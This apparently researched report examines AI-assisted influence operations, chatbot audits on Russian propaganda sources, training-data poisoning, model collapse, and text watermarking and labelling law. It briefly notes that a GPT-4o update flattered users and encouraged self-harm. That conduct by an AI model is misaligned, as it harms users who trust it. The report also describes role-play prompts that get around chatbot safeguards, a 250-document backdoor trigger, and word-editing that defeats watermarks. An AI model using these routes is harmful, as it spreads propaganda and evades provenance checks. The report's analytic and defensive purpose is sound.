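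Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, describes how the operators used Clark's name to hire the researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many with original research. Anyone who contacted the writers would have reached honest researchers, who would probably have vouched for their employer. Expensive signs of credibility, such as a paid research staff, are therefore good evidence only against operators who can't afford them.

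Research on the Indian diaspora had no obvious use in a campaign meant mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The operators may have been making a name credible so they could use it later, much as DC Weekly's rewritten news helped its invented stories pass as real.

They also posed as Peruvian education officials in Lima and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War era, whom Moscow has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators' reports, some schools held the events and sent back photographs.

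Articles accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them. OpenAI confirmed that the articles existed. If the events did take place, a careful reporter could have verified the story by calling a school, without discovering that Russian operators had arranged it.

The operators' account needs some caution, because they used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors and in some of them claimed successes in which they had played no part. The reports also describe campaigns that, as NPR notes, nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

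### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operators in OpenAI's October 2026 report invented seven journalists and used their names to offer real publications articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk describes most of these publications as small or medium-sized outlets that cover international affairs or the Middle East. About a dozen of them published or republished nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

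The seven names together accounted for about six articles a month, while DC Weekly had averaged more than 90 a day in 2023. The Iranian operators did not need to publish that much because each article carried the reputation of an outlet that already had readers.

The Iran-based network used ChatGPT to improve long articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. It also generated batches of comments in English and Persian that portrayed the United States as aggressive and Iran as a victim resisting pressure, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

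A reader who checked one of the outlets would have found a real publication with a real history. Only the author was fake, so the editor was best placed to notice. Once an invented journalist had articles in two or three real outlets, the next one was easier to place, because an editor who searched for the name would find a record that looked genuine.

The method is older than this case. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes ChatGPT users, probably in China, whose long Spanish articles appeared on Latin American news sites. Almost all the sites credited the articles to an individual, sometimes one with a connection to a Chinese company.

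### How much of the faked authority did AI write?

AI wrote little of what made these sources look authoritative. The Burke Institute's scholarship was mostly stolen, and employees did much of the Social Research Center's research. The seven journalists' articles were at least partly AI-assisted, though nobody has published an estimate of how much of each a model wrote. The articles' authority came mainly from the outlets that accepted them.

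Looking for machine-written text is an unreliable way to find counterfeit sources. Even an accurate AI detector would pass a stolen paper by a real professor, because a person wrote it, and would flag many harmless sites that use a chatbot to tidy their prose.

The language model mostly saved labour on the supporting work of promotion, translation, pitches and paperwork. A few people who write poor English can now deal with editors and audiences in several languages. Before, they would have needed a translator and a little more time.

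Three cases from OpenAI can't show what is typical, because the company mainly sees operations that use ChatGPT. The Wire by Acutus is evidence that a mostly machine-written outlet with invented reporters is feasible. Such an outlet may also be easier to recognise, since a machine-written email led to this one's exposure.

### The liar's dividend

Easily made fakes also harm genuine sources. In the Bayesian example, the reader's confidence in a well-written site falls from 95% to 60% once fakes are well written too, even if the site is honest. A national newspaper can rely on its history and its reachable staff, but a new local site or a little-known institute often can't. Justified suspicion will therefore fall hardest on honest publishers that haven't had time to build a record.

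People with something to hide can exploit this suspicion by calling a true report fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that measured this benefit, run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, calling the story false and misleading. One version stressed that it is hard to know what is true nowadays, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated whether they would support,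 defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Two of the experiments, the second an exact repeat of the first, also compared written reports with video of the same remarks. The table shows the increase in support compared with no response, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Researchers in this field consider 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| The politician's claim | Written report, 2021 | Written report, 2022 | Video |
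|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect in either year |
| Opponents are behind the story | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect in 2021; 0.14 in 2022 |

In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read the report and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who read a response calling it misinformation, the share was 32% to 34%. In the repeat, the share fell less, from 58% to about 49%.

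A separate experiment compared three responses from politicians: claiming that truth is hard to know, apologizing, and plainly denying without mentioning misinformation. The claim won more support than the apology, but Schiff and colleagues describe it only as "at least as effective" as the plain denial. Politicians have always been able to deny things, so the experiments are weak evidence that public worry about fakes has given liars a new advantage.

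It is also unclear why the claims worked. They did not consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, and they generally did not reduce trust in the media. Some participants may have believed the report and welcomed an excuse to keep supporting the politician. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a short summary of the research, reports that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain.

The finding that false denials are less effective against video may be out of date. The final experiments took place the month ChatGPT launched, before convincing AI-generated video was widely available. People who have since seen many fake videos might believe a politician's denial more readily. The results for written reports are less likely to be out of date, since people already knew in 2021 that someone could make up a text.

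### Does doubt drive readers away from real news?

Warnings about AI can also make people doubt genuine reports. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) describes an online experiment that taught people about generative AI and political disinformation. It treats the ability to tell true news from false as separate from a general tendency to think news is false, because someone who rejects every report avoids the fakes but learns nothing from the genuine ones. The experiment found that information about generative AI made news less believable to participants.

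Lower trust need not mean fewer readers, however. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and some website visitors through a pop-up, to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 were subscribers.

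About half the participants, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. They got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The others answered questions about the countries where similar pictures had been taken, and got 88% right. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of discovering how hard AI pictures are to recognise.

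The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also slightly reduced trust in every news outlet and social media platform in the survey, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. Overall, trust fell by 0.05 standard deviations in the 2026 results, compared with 0.1 in an earlier summary by Campante and colleagues.

Yet people who took the AI quiz then read the newspaper more. Among the roughly 6,000 participants whose behaviour on the website researchers could follow, the AI-quiz group made about 2.5% more daily visits than the other group over the next three days. After five months, the share still subscribing was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI-quiz group. That is roughly 35 people in a group of 3,000, but because so few readers cancel, it amounts to about a third fewer cancellations.

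The researchers explain the result with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and AI fakes make every source less accurate, but they do less damage to a newspaper that checks its pictures than to a site that does not. Suppose AI adds one error per hundred stories to the newspaper and four per hundred to every other source. Readers should then trust the newspaper a little less than before but have a stronger reason to choose it over the alternatives.

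This is encouraging for established newspapers, but the participants were unusual. Almost all of them already paid for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and they gave it an average of 2.9 out of 3 for trust. The quiz used pictures, so machine-written articles might have had a different effect. One of the researchers works for the newspaper. The effect on concern probably faded as well, since a survey of a different, smaller sample in February 2026 found none.

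The experiment can't show what happens to people who have no trusted newspaper to return to. The closest group was people who had seldom visited the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* before the quiz, and their visits did not increase.

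## What happens when chatbots and search engines rely on polluted sources?

Someone who asks a chatbot about the news may never see the pages its answer is based on. If those pages are propaganda, the chatbot may repeat a false claim in confident prose, without the clumsy layout or unfamiliar site name that might have made the reader suspicious.

Several audits have found chatbots relying on polluted sources, but their estimates of how often range from 5% of answers to about 70%. Much of the difference comes from the questions asked. Chatbots usually answer plain questions about well-known falsehoods correctly, but they do much worse when hardly any reliable pages cover the subject or when the user asks for propaganda.

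### Two routes into an answer

A published page can affect a chatbot's answer through training or through live search.

Developers train a model on text collected from the web, often from archives such as Common Crawl, after removing duplicates and low-quality pages. The model learns to predict this text, so it is more likely to write a claim that appears there often, though it doesn't store a list of sources. New text takes months or years to reach a model this way. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was trained on text up to December 2023, so a page published in January 2024 could not affect it through training.

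Live search is much faster. When a user asks a question, the system sends a query to a search engine, copies passages from some of the results, and gives them to the model along with the question. The AI summaries above ordinary search results work in much the same way. A page can influence answers as soon as the search engine has indexed it. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) described a chatbot citing a propaganda article that was about two weeks old.

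The routes also differ in how easily a company can correct them. It can block a site from live search, and the next answer will not draw on it. Harmful training data is harder to correct. A developer can give the model extra training on correct answers or make it search before replying, but neither method reliably removes what the model has learned. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, says that the only fix is to retrain the model at great expense, which is too strong given these other options. Even after a developer corrects an open-weight model, people who have already downloaded it keep the uncorrected copy.

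DFRLab also cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model with 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Getting a model to repeat a false claim that thousands of other pages contradict is a different task, and probably a harder one.

### The Pravda network

Most of the argument about polluted sources concerns Pravda, also called Portal Kombat, a network of about 150 websites. The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, automatically translated into dozens of languages.

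In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the network's content was meant for machines to read. Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that language models will absorb or cite it. The sites were almost unusable for people, with no search function and unreliable scrolling, and hardly anyone visited them. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

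Grooming was one of three motives the group considered. The operators might also want to saturate the web so that people and reference sites come across the material, or to make claims more believable by repeating them in several places. A bad website with no readers is consistent with all three motives, but it would also be consistent with a contractor producing articles simply because the client pays for each one.

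The group's argument from timing is weak because NewsGuard dates the network's launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, while the group dates it to February 2023, a few months after. The difference may depend on whether one counts the older sites in the wider Portal Kombat network.

The best-known figure about the network, 3.6 million articles a year, is also a rough estimate. Researchers counted the output of ten of its 97 distinct sites over 48 hours and scaled up. One Serbian-language site produced more than half of the articles in the sample. The researchers thought their total was too low because the sample left out the much busier American site. NewsGuard repeated the figure as a count for 2024 and wrote that the articles were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", although chatbots cited 92 of them in its own audit.

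There is better evidence that other Russian propagandists want to influence chatbots. CopyCop's John Mark Dougan told a Moscow audience in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm that runs influence operations, describe fabricated reference sites aimed at search engines and AI systems, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026). One leaked plan, translated in the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, includes imitations of Wikipedia meant to outrank the original. These documents show what the agency promised its clients, and it had an incentive to promise a lot. Neither Dougan nor the agency is known to run Pravda.

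### Two audits, 33% and 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, debunked them in 48%, and gave no useful response in the rest.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025, they sent 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern to four chatbots, with four separate runs of each chatbot in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

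| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each as a neutral question, a leading question and a malicious request | Five prompts from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure Pravda stories |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caution | Confirming it |
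| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.55% of 450 | 5% of 416 |
| Answers that cited Pravda | 12% | 8% |

NewsGuard's 33.55% figure can't show how often chatbots would mislead an ordinary user, because 150 of the 450 prompts were malicious and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the three kinds of prompt. In the malicious prompts, analysts posed as someone trying to produce misinformation, and some of these prompts included instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. The figure amounts to 151 failures, so based on the total alone, malicious prompts could account for all but one of them. NewsGuard's examples show that chatbots also failed on plainer questions. Four of the ten wrongly confirmed that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

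A later test in Armenia shows how large the effect of wording can be. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on seven false or manipulative narratives, using the same three kinds of prompt in three languages. Of the 504 answers, the share that contained direct propaganda was:

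- 7.2% for neutral questions
- 4.2% for leading questions, perhaps because an openly false premise is easier for a model to recognise
- 53.3% for requests to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and write an article

The three rates average about 22%, three times the rate for someone who simply asks. The role-playing requests also measure how well a chatbot's safeguards work, because a user who asks for propaganda and gets it has found a weak safeguard, which may have nothing to do with polluted sources.

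The choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap between NewsGuard's result and the Harvard journal's. The five prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 failures came from those five prompts, their failure rate would be 13%. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues left out, and companies may have made changes in the weeks after its report. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), an article by a NewsGuard editor, reports that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda by May 2025.

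Scoring probably explains some of the remaining difference. The two audits found Pravda links at fairly similar rates, 12% and 8%, so the chatbots seem to have come across the sites about equally often. The audits differed in how the chatbots' answers treated the claims and how strictly the researchers judged those answers. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of lumping repeated claims together with claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. This is partly fair, because NewsGuard counted a claim repeated with a warning as misinformation, though it put clear debunks in a separate category.

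The 5% figure also understates the problem. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claims, about a third presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which could lead readers to think a made-up story was disputed.

### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues blame the failures on data voids, topics with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the search results. Chatbots cited Pravda in 20 of the 160 answers about obscure Pravda stories and 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts, which were also very specific. None of the 34 citations came in response to the three prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that if propagandists had successfully groomed the models, Pravda should have turned up for every kind of prompt.

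They also doubt that the network was aiming at data voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. This argument is less convincing, because an operator who copies everything automatically, at almost no cost, will fill many voids without having to find them.

The two explanations are compatible, because grooming is something a publisher attempts, and it is most likely to work in a data void. Propagandists can create the void themselves by inventing an event, since there is almost always no reliable coverage of it until someone debunks it. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military denied that any such instructor existed, but no reliable outlet had written about him before, and several chatbots repeated the story.

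Small languages have a similar problem all the time. Sadeghi reports tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Finnish, Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and Gaelic, where there are fewer reliable sources to cite instead.

### What the 2026 audits add

The most direct test of data voids came in October 2026. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, reports how chatbots answered questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

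Answers counted as "repeated" include those that named the source and warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. These rates are still high, but they apply only to questions chosen because reliable coverage was missing. They fit the Armenian result, where 11 of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions concerned a single story, that famous artists were criticising the prime minister.

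The answers were also inconsistent. Researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some answers presented the claim as fact, others attributed it to Russia's defence ministry with or without a caution, and at least one said there was no evidence for it. A single test can therefore make a chatbot look more or less reliable than it is.

Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, describes an audit by the British think tank Demos. The audit tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. The models handled the material in a way that could help the propagandists in 16.6% of answers, rejected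 or debunked it in 52%, and discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions in another 30.9%.

OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral made a similar point about its raw models. The objection is reasonable when applied to ordinary ChatGPT users, but weaker for the many companies that build products on cheap models of this kind.

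Other audits count citations, which produces larger numbers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, and nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets, as The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, found that most answers about international conflicts cited propaganda aligned with US adversaries. These counts are harder to interpret because an answer can cite Russian state media to report what Russia says or to refute it.

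Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report for NewsGuard that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which leaves users uninformed but does not tell them anything false.

### What have models absorbed in training?

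The audits mostly test live search, so they provide little evidence about training. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for Pravda and found that the number of English-language pages had risen from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. A single release of the archive contains about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 would be 0.002% of it, but even a small number of pages could matter on a subject that few other sites cover.

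A model doesn't necessarily learn from every page in the Common Crawl archive. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 the opening sentences of known articles and checked whether it could continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. It could not reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered them out. The archive saved only empty pages from a Chinese network, because the network's pages loaded their text with a script that the archive's software doesn't run.

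Llama 3.1 is too old to have learned much from Pravda, because most of Pravda's articles appeared after the model's training data ended. The RT result also comes from a version of the model without the later training that turns it into a chatbot, and a model that can reproduce an article won't necessarily repeat its claims as fact when someone asks a question.

The stronger evidence concerns ordinary state media. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched open training data, ran training experiments and audited commercial models. They found that state-controlled media in the training data influences how models discuss politics. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models completed memorised phrases from state media more often than the models in the paper did. A government that controls its country's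 press can therefore affect language models without trying to groom them, by publishing a great deal for its own citizens.

### When copies look like confirmation

Repetition can mislead software for the same reason it misleads people who mistake three websites with one owner for three independent sources. Suppose a chatbot retrieves ten pages about a rumour, of which eight are copies of one invented story and two are independent reports that contradict it. Counting pages gives eight to two in favour of the rumour, but grouping them first by where their information came from gives two to one against it.

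Copies are easy to group when they are identical and much harder to group after translation or rewording. Grouping can fail even within one site. When NewsGuard asked why President Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Trump's social media platform, one chatbot explained a ban that had never happened and cited three articles, all from the same Pravda site.

Chatbots sometimes trace a claim to its origin. Asked about Volnoye, Claude reported that every account it found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. That is more useful to a reader than a list of links. AI companies don't publish how much weight their systems give to the number of sources, so outsiders can't tell how often repetition alone changes an answer.

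Persuasive false evidence can make models worse at recognising misinformation. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested whether models could still recognise misinformation after reading fabricated evidence in its favour. In the hardest version, after three rounds of evidence, their accuracy fell by between 43.8% and 82.5% of its original level. The researchers supplied the evidence themselves, so the experiment measures how models react to convincing fabricated evidence, not how often they would encounter it.

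Blocking sites that copy a false claim doesn't necessarily stop chatbots from repeating it, because removing bad pages from a data void doesn't add better ones. After some chatbots stopped citing Pravda, NewsGuard found them repeating the same claims from other propaganda sites. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose searches returned those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. Ten answers agreed with the false claim without the list and 13 did with it, a difference too small to be meaningful.

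Search systems may also favour machine-written text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Perplexity Trap* that retrieval software built on language models tends to rate predictable text as more relevant, which gives model-written text an advantage. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *AI–AI bias* that models choosing between descriptions of products, research papers and films preferred the machine-written ones more often than people did. The advantage is evidently not overwhelming in practice, since the chatbots in Graphite's study mostly cited human-written articles.

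### Model collapse

Machine-written text could also damage future models even if it contains no falsehoods. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took a small language model from Meta and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained a fresh copy of the model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. Later generations became worse at predicting genuine Wikipedia text. By the ninth, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Rare material disappears first, because a model seldom produces it and the next model may never see it.

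The damage depended on discarding the human text, and the decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested models of text, images and molecules. Errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. In a simple mathematical version, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while accumulation keeps it below about 1.64 times its starting level for any number of generations. The web is closer to accumulation, because old pages mostly stay online and, Visokay and colleagues estimate, about three-quarters of pages still contain no AI text. Collapse as severe as in the jackrabbit example is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep human writing in the training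 data, although a large share of poor synthetic text could still make a model worse than it would otherwise be.

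## Which defences fit the changed problem, and what do they miss?

Defences against harmful machine-written text can act on the model, the text it produces, the companies that send readers and money to the pages that publish it, or the reader. Goldstein and colleagues proposed a similar sequence in 2023, when the debate was mostly about access to models. Controlling access still makes sense against propagandists who use closed commercial systems. But most slop is legal and breaks no developer's rules, so search engines and advertisers have more influence over it than developers do. Propagandists who run open-weight models avoid both developers' bans and the watermarks that EU law now requires.

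### Bans and refusals

Nobody has measured how much propaganda companies prevent by banning accounts and training their closed models to refuse requests. To measure this, someone would have to compare an operation's output before and after a ban, including anything the operation made with other companies' models.

The known cases suggest that refusals and bans have a modest direct effect. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead with other tools. Investigations may do more good than bans, because they can connect a user's requests with fake accounts and invented journalists. Social media companies can then remove the accounts, and editors can check what they have published, even if the operators switch to another model.

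Bans and refusals do little to stop ordinary slop, because the requests look harmless and publishing the results unread is usually legal. A developer might notice a customer who generates 36,000 articles a month, but an online shop that orders product descriptions in bulk would look much the same. At Gemini's estimated prices, the article publisher would bring in only $36 a month, too little to cover an investigation.

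A developer can do even less about a model running on someone else's servers, as CopyCop's very likely are.

### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

The US government considered this question soon after the LLaMA leak. An executive order in October 2023 required the Department of Commerce to report on models with widely available weights. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

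People who favour restrictions can point out that open-weight release is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Users have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The best open-weight models are only an estimated 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a propagandist banned by one company can switch to an open-weight model without losing much capability.

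Opponents argue that restricting open weights would sacrifice real benefits. Kapoor and colleagues mention hospitals and banks that can't send confidential data to a developer, and researchers who need an unchanged model to repeat an experiment. Open weights also let more people decide what a model may say, a decision that a few companies make for closed models.

For propaganda, the more damaging objection is that restrictions would come too late. People have already downloaded Llama 3, which did at least as well as closed models in Williams and colleagues' test of short texts. A ban on new releases would therefore leave propagandists with models good enough for most of what they do. It also would not bind developers in other countries.

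Developers could instead try to make open-weight models harder to misuse. Removing material from the training data seems to work for some technical knowledge, such as parts of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Casper and colleagues report that it works less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, and that nobody knows how well it would work for abilities closely tied to useful ones. Rewriting news in a particular tone is probably one of those abilities, since both honest editors and propagandists can use it.

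Disinformation is therefore one of the weaker reasons to restrict new open-weight models. The case for restriction is stronger where open weights have clearly added to a severe harm. Casper and colleagues note, for example, that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer's software puts into a model's output. Google DeepMind's SynthID has versions for text and images. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the text method.

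A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey" in a sentence about the weather. Normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they match those the key would have produced.

A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the key gives each possible next word a score of 0 or 1, in a pattern that changes with the preceding words. About half the words in human text will score 1 by chance. Suppose the watermark raises that share to 60%, and the developer sets the detector to flag only 1% of human texts:

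| Length of text | Typical chance variation in the share | Watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5 percentage points | 37% |
| 200 tokens | 3.5 points | 70% |
| 400 tokens | 2.5 points | 96% |

The watermark adds ten percentage points at every length, but chance variation can hide it in a short text.

If each score depends on a word and the four words before it, editing one word can spoil five scores. Changing a quarter of the words at random leaves only about 24% of the scores intact (0.75⁵), and the detection rate for the 400-token text falls from 96% to about 8%.

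OpenAI's results for its own method, textGrain, follow a similar pattern. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words changed. It was substantially lower for mathematics, where the writer has less choice of words.

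Rewritten news probably falls between psychology and mathematics in how much room it leaves for a watermark, because a model has to preserve names, figures and quotations. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot influence the choice.

A detected watermark doesn't show that a text is false, or even that a model was its original author. If a reporter writes an article in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every English word. A text without a watermark may still come from another company's model.

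A propagandist with an open-weight model can usually avoid this kind of watermark, because the software that picks each word creates the pattern, and whoever runs the model controls that software. Watermarks can be unreliable on closed services too. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some older Claude models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

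### Signed records

The other main technique attaches a record to a file showing how someone made or edited it. The most widely used standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software creates the record and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the file has changed since.

This works for pictures, audio and documents such as PDFs, as long as the record stays attached. A screenshot removes it, and saving the file in another format can too. Plain text has nowhere to keep the record, so copying an article's words into a new page leaves it behind.

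Signed records may be more useful for proving that something is genuine. A newspaper could sign its photographs so that readers could recognise imitations of the paper. But a signature identifies the signer without showing that the signer is honest. The International Burke Institute could have signed its stolen articles and obtained valid records.

### What EU law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that supply AI systems and those that publish the output. Suppliers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Publishers must tell readers when text that informs the public "on matters of public interest" was generated or altered by AI.

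The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but a late amendment gave suppliers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The amendment did not delay the duty on publishers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a recognised way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show regulators that its own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among them.

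The code requires both a watermark and a signed record for most images, audio and video. For plain text, it requires only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Critics had complained that watermarks would make AI writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The threshold also exempts most social media comments, which fake accounts produce in large numbers.

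Companies have applied the rules differently. Anthropic watermarks the output of supported Claude models worldwide. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text by default only for eligible users in the EU. Customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. A content farm outside the EU that generates articles through such software would therefore usually publish them without a watermark.

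Most readers can't check for text watermarks either. The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, including journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results may mislead people. Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted theirs. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

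Even experts currently need a separate detector for each company. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their mistakes are unrelated, almost 10% of human texts will be wrongly flagged by at least one detector. The code requires companies to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A shared system would save time, but it would still have to account for the false positives that add up across detectors.

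The duty on publishers has a large exemption. They need not label a text if somebody takes editorial responsibility for it and it has been through human review or editorial control. This is reasonable for a newspaper whose editors check a model's draft. A content farm that publishes articles unread would not qualify, but this could be hard to enforce. Publishers must identify the responsible person and document their procedures, but Freshfields notes that they don't have to record each review, so a regulator might struggle to prove that nobody had read a particular article.

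The law also doesn't require labels on text generated before 2 August 2026, as Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* notes. New articles may gradually become easier to identify, but several years of older machine-written pages will remain unmarked.

### China's labelling rules

China introduced mandatory labels earlier, on 1 September 2025. Its rules require visible notices on AI-generated material that might mislead the public, and hidden labels in a file's metadata. For text, the visible notice can appear at the beginning, end or a suitable point in between.

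China gives social media platforms a more active role than the EU does. Platforms in China must look for hidden labels and tell users when a post is AI-generated. If a post has no label but the platform finds signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. The EU's code only encourages platforms to preserve the marks that suppliers attach.

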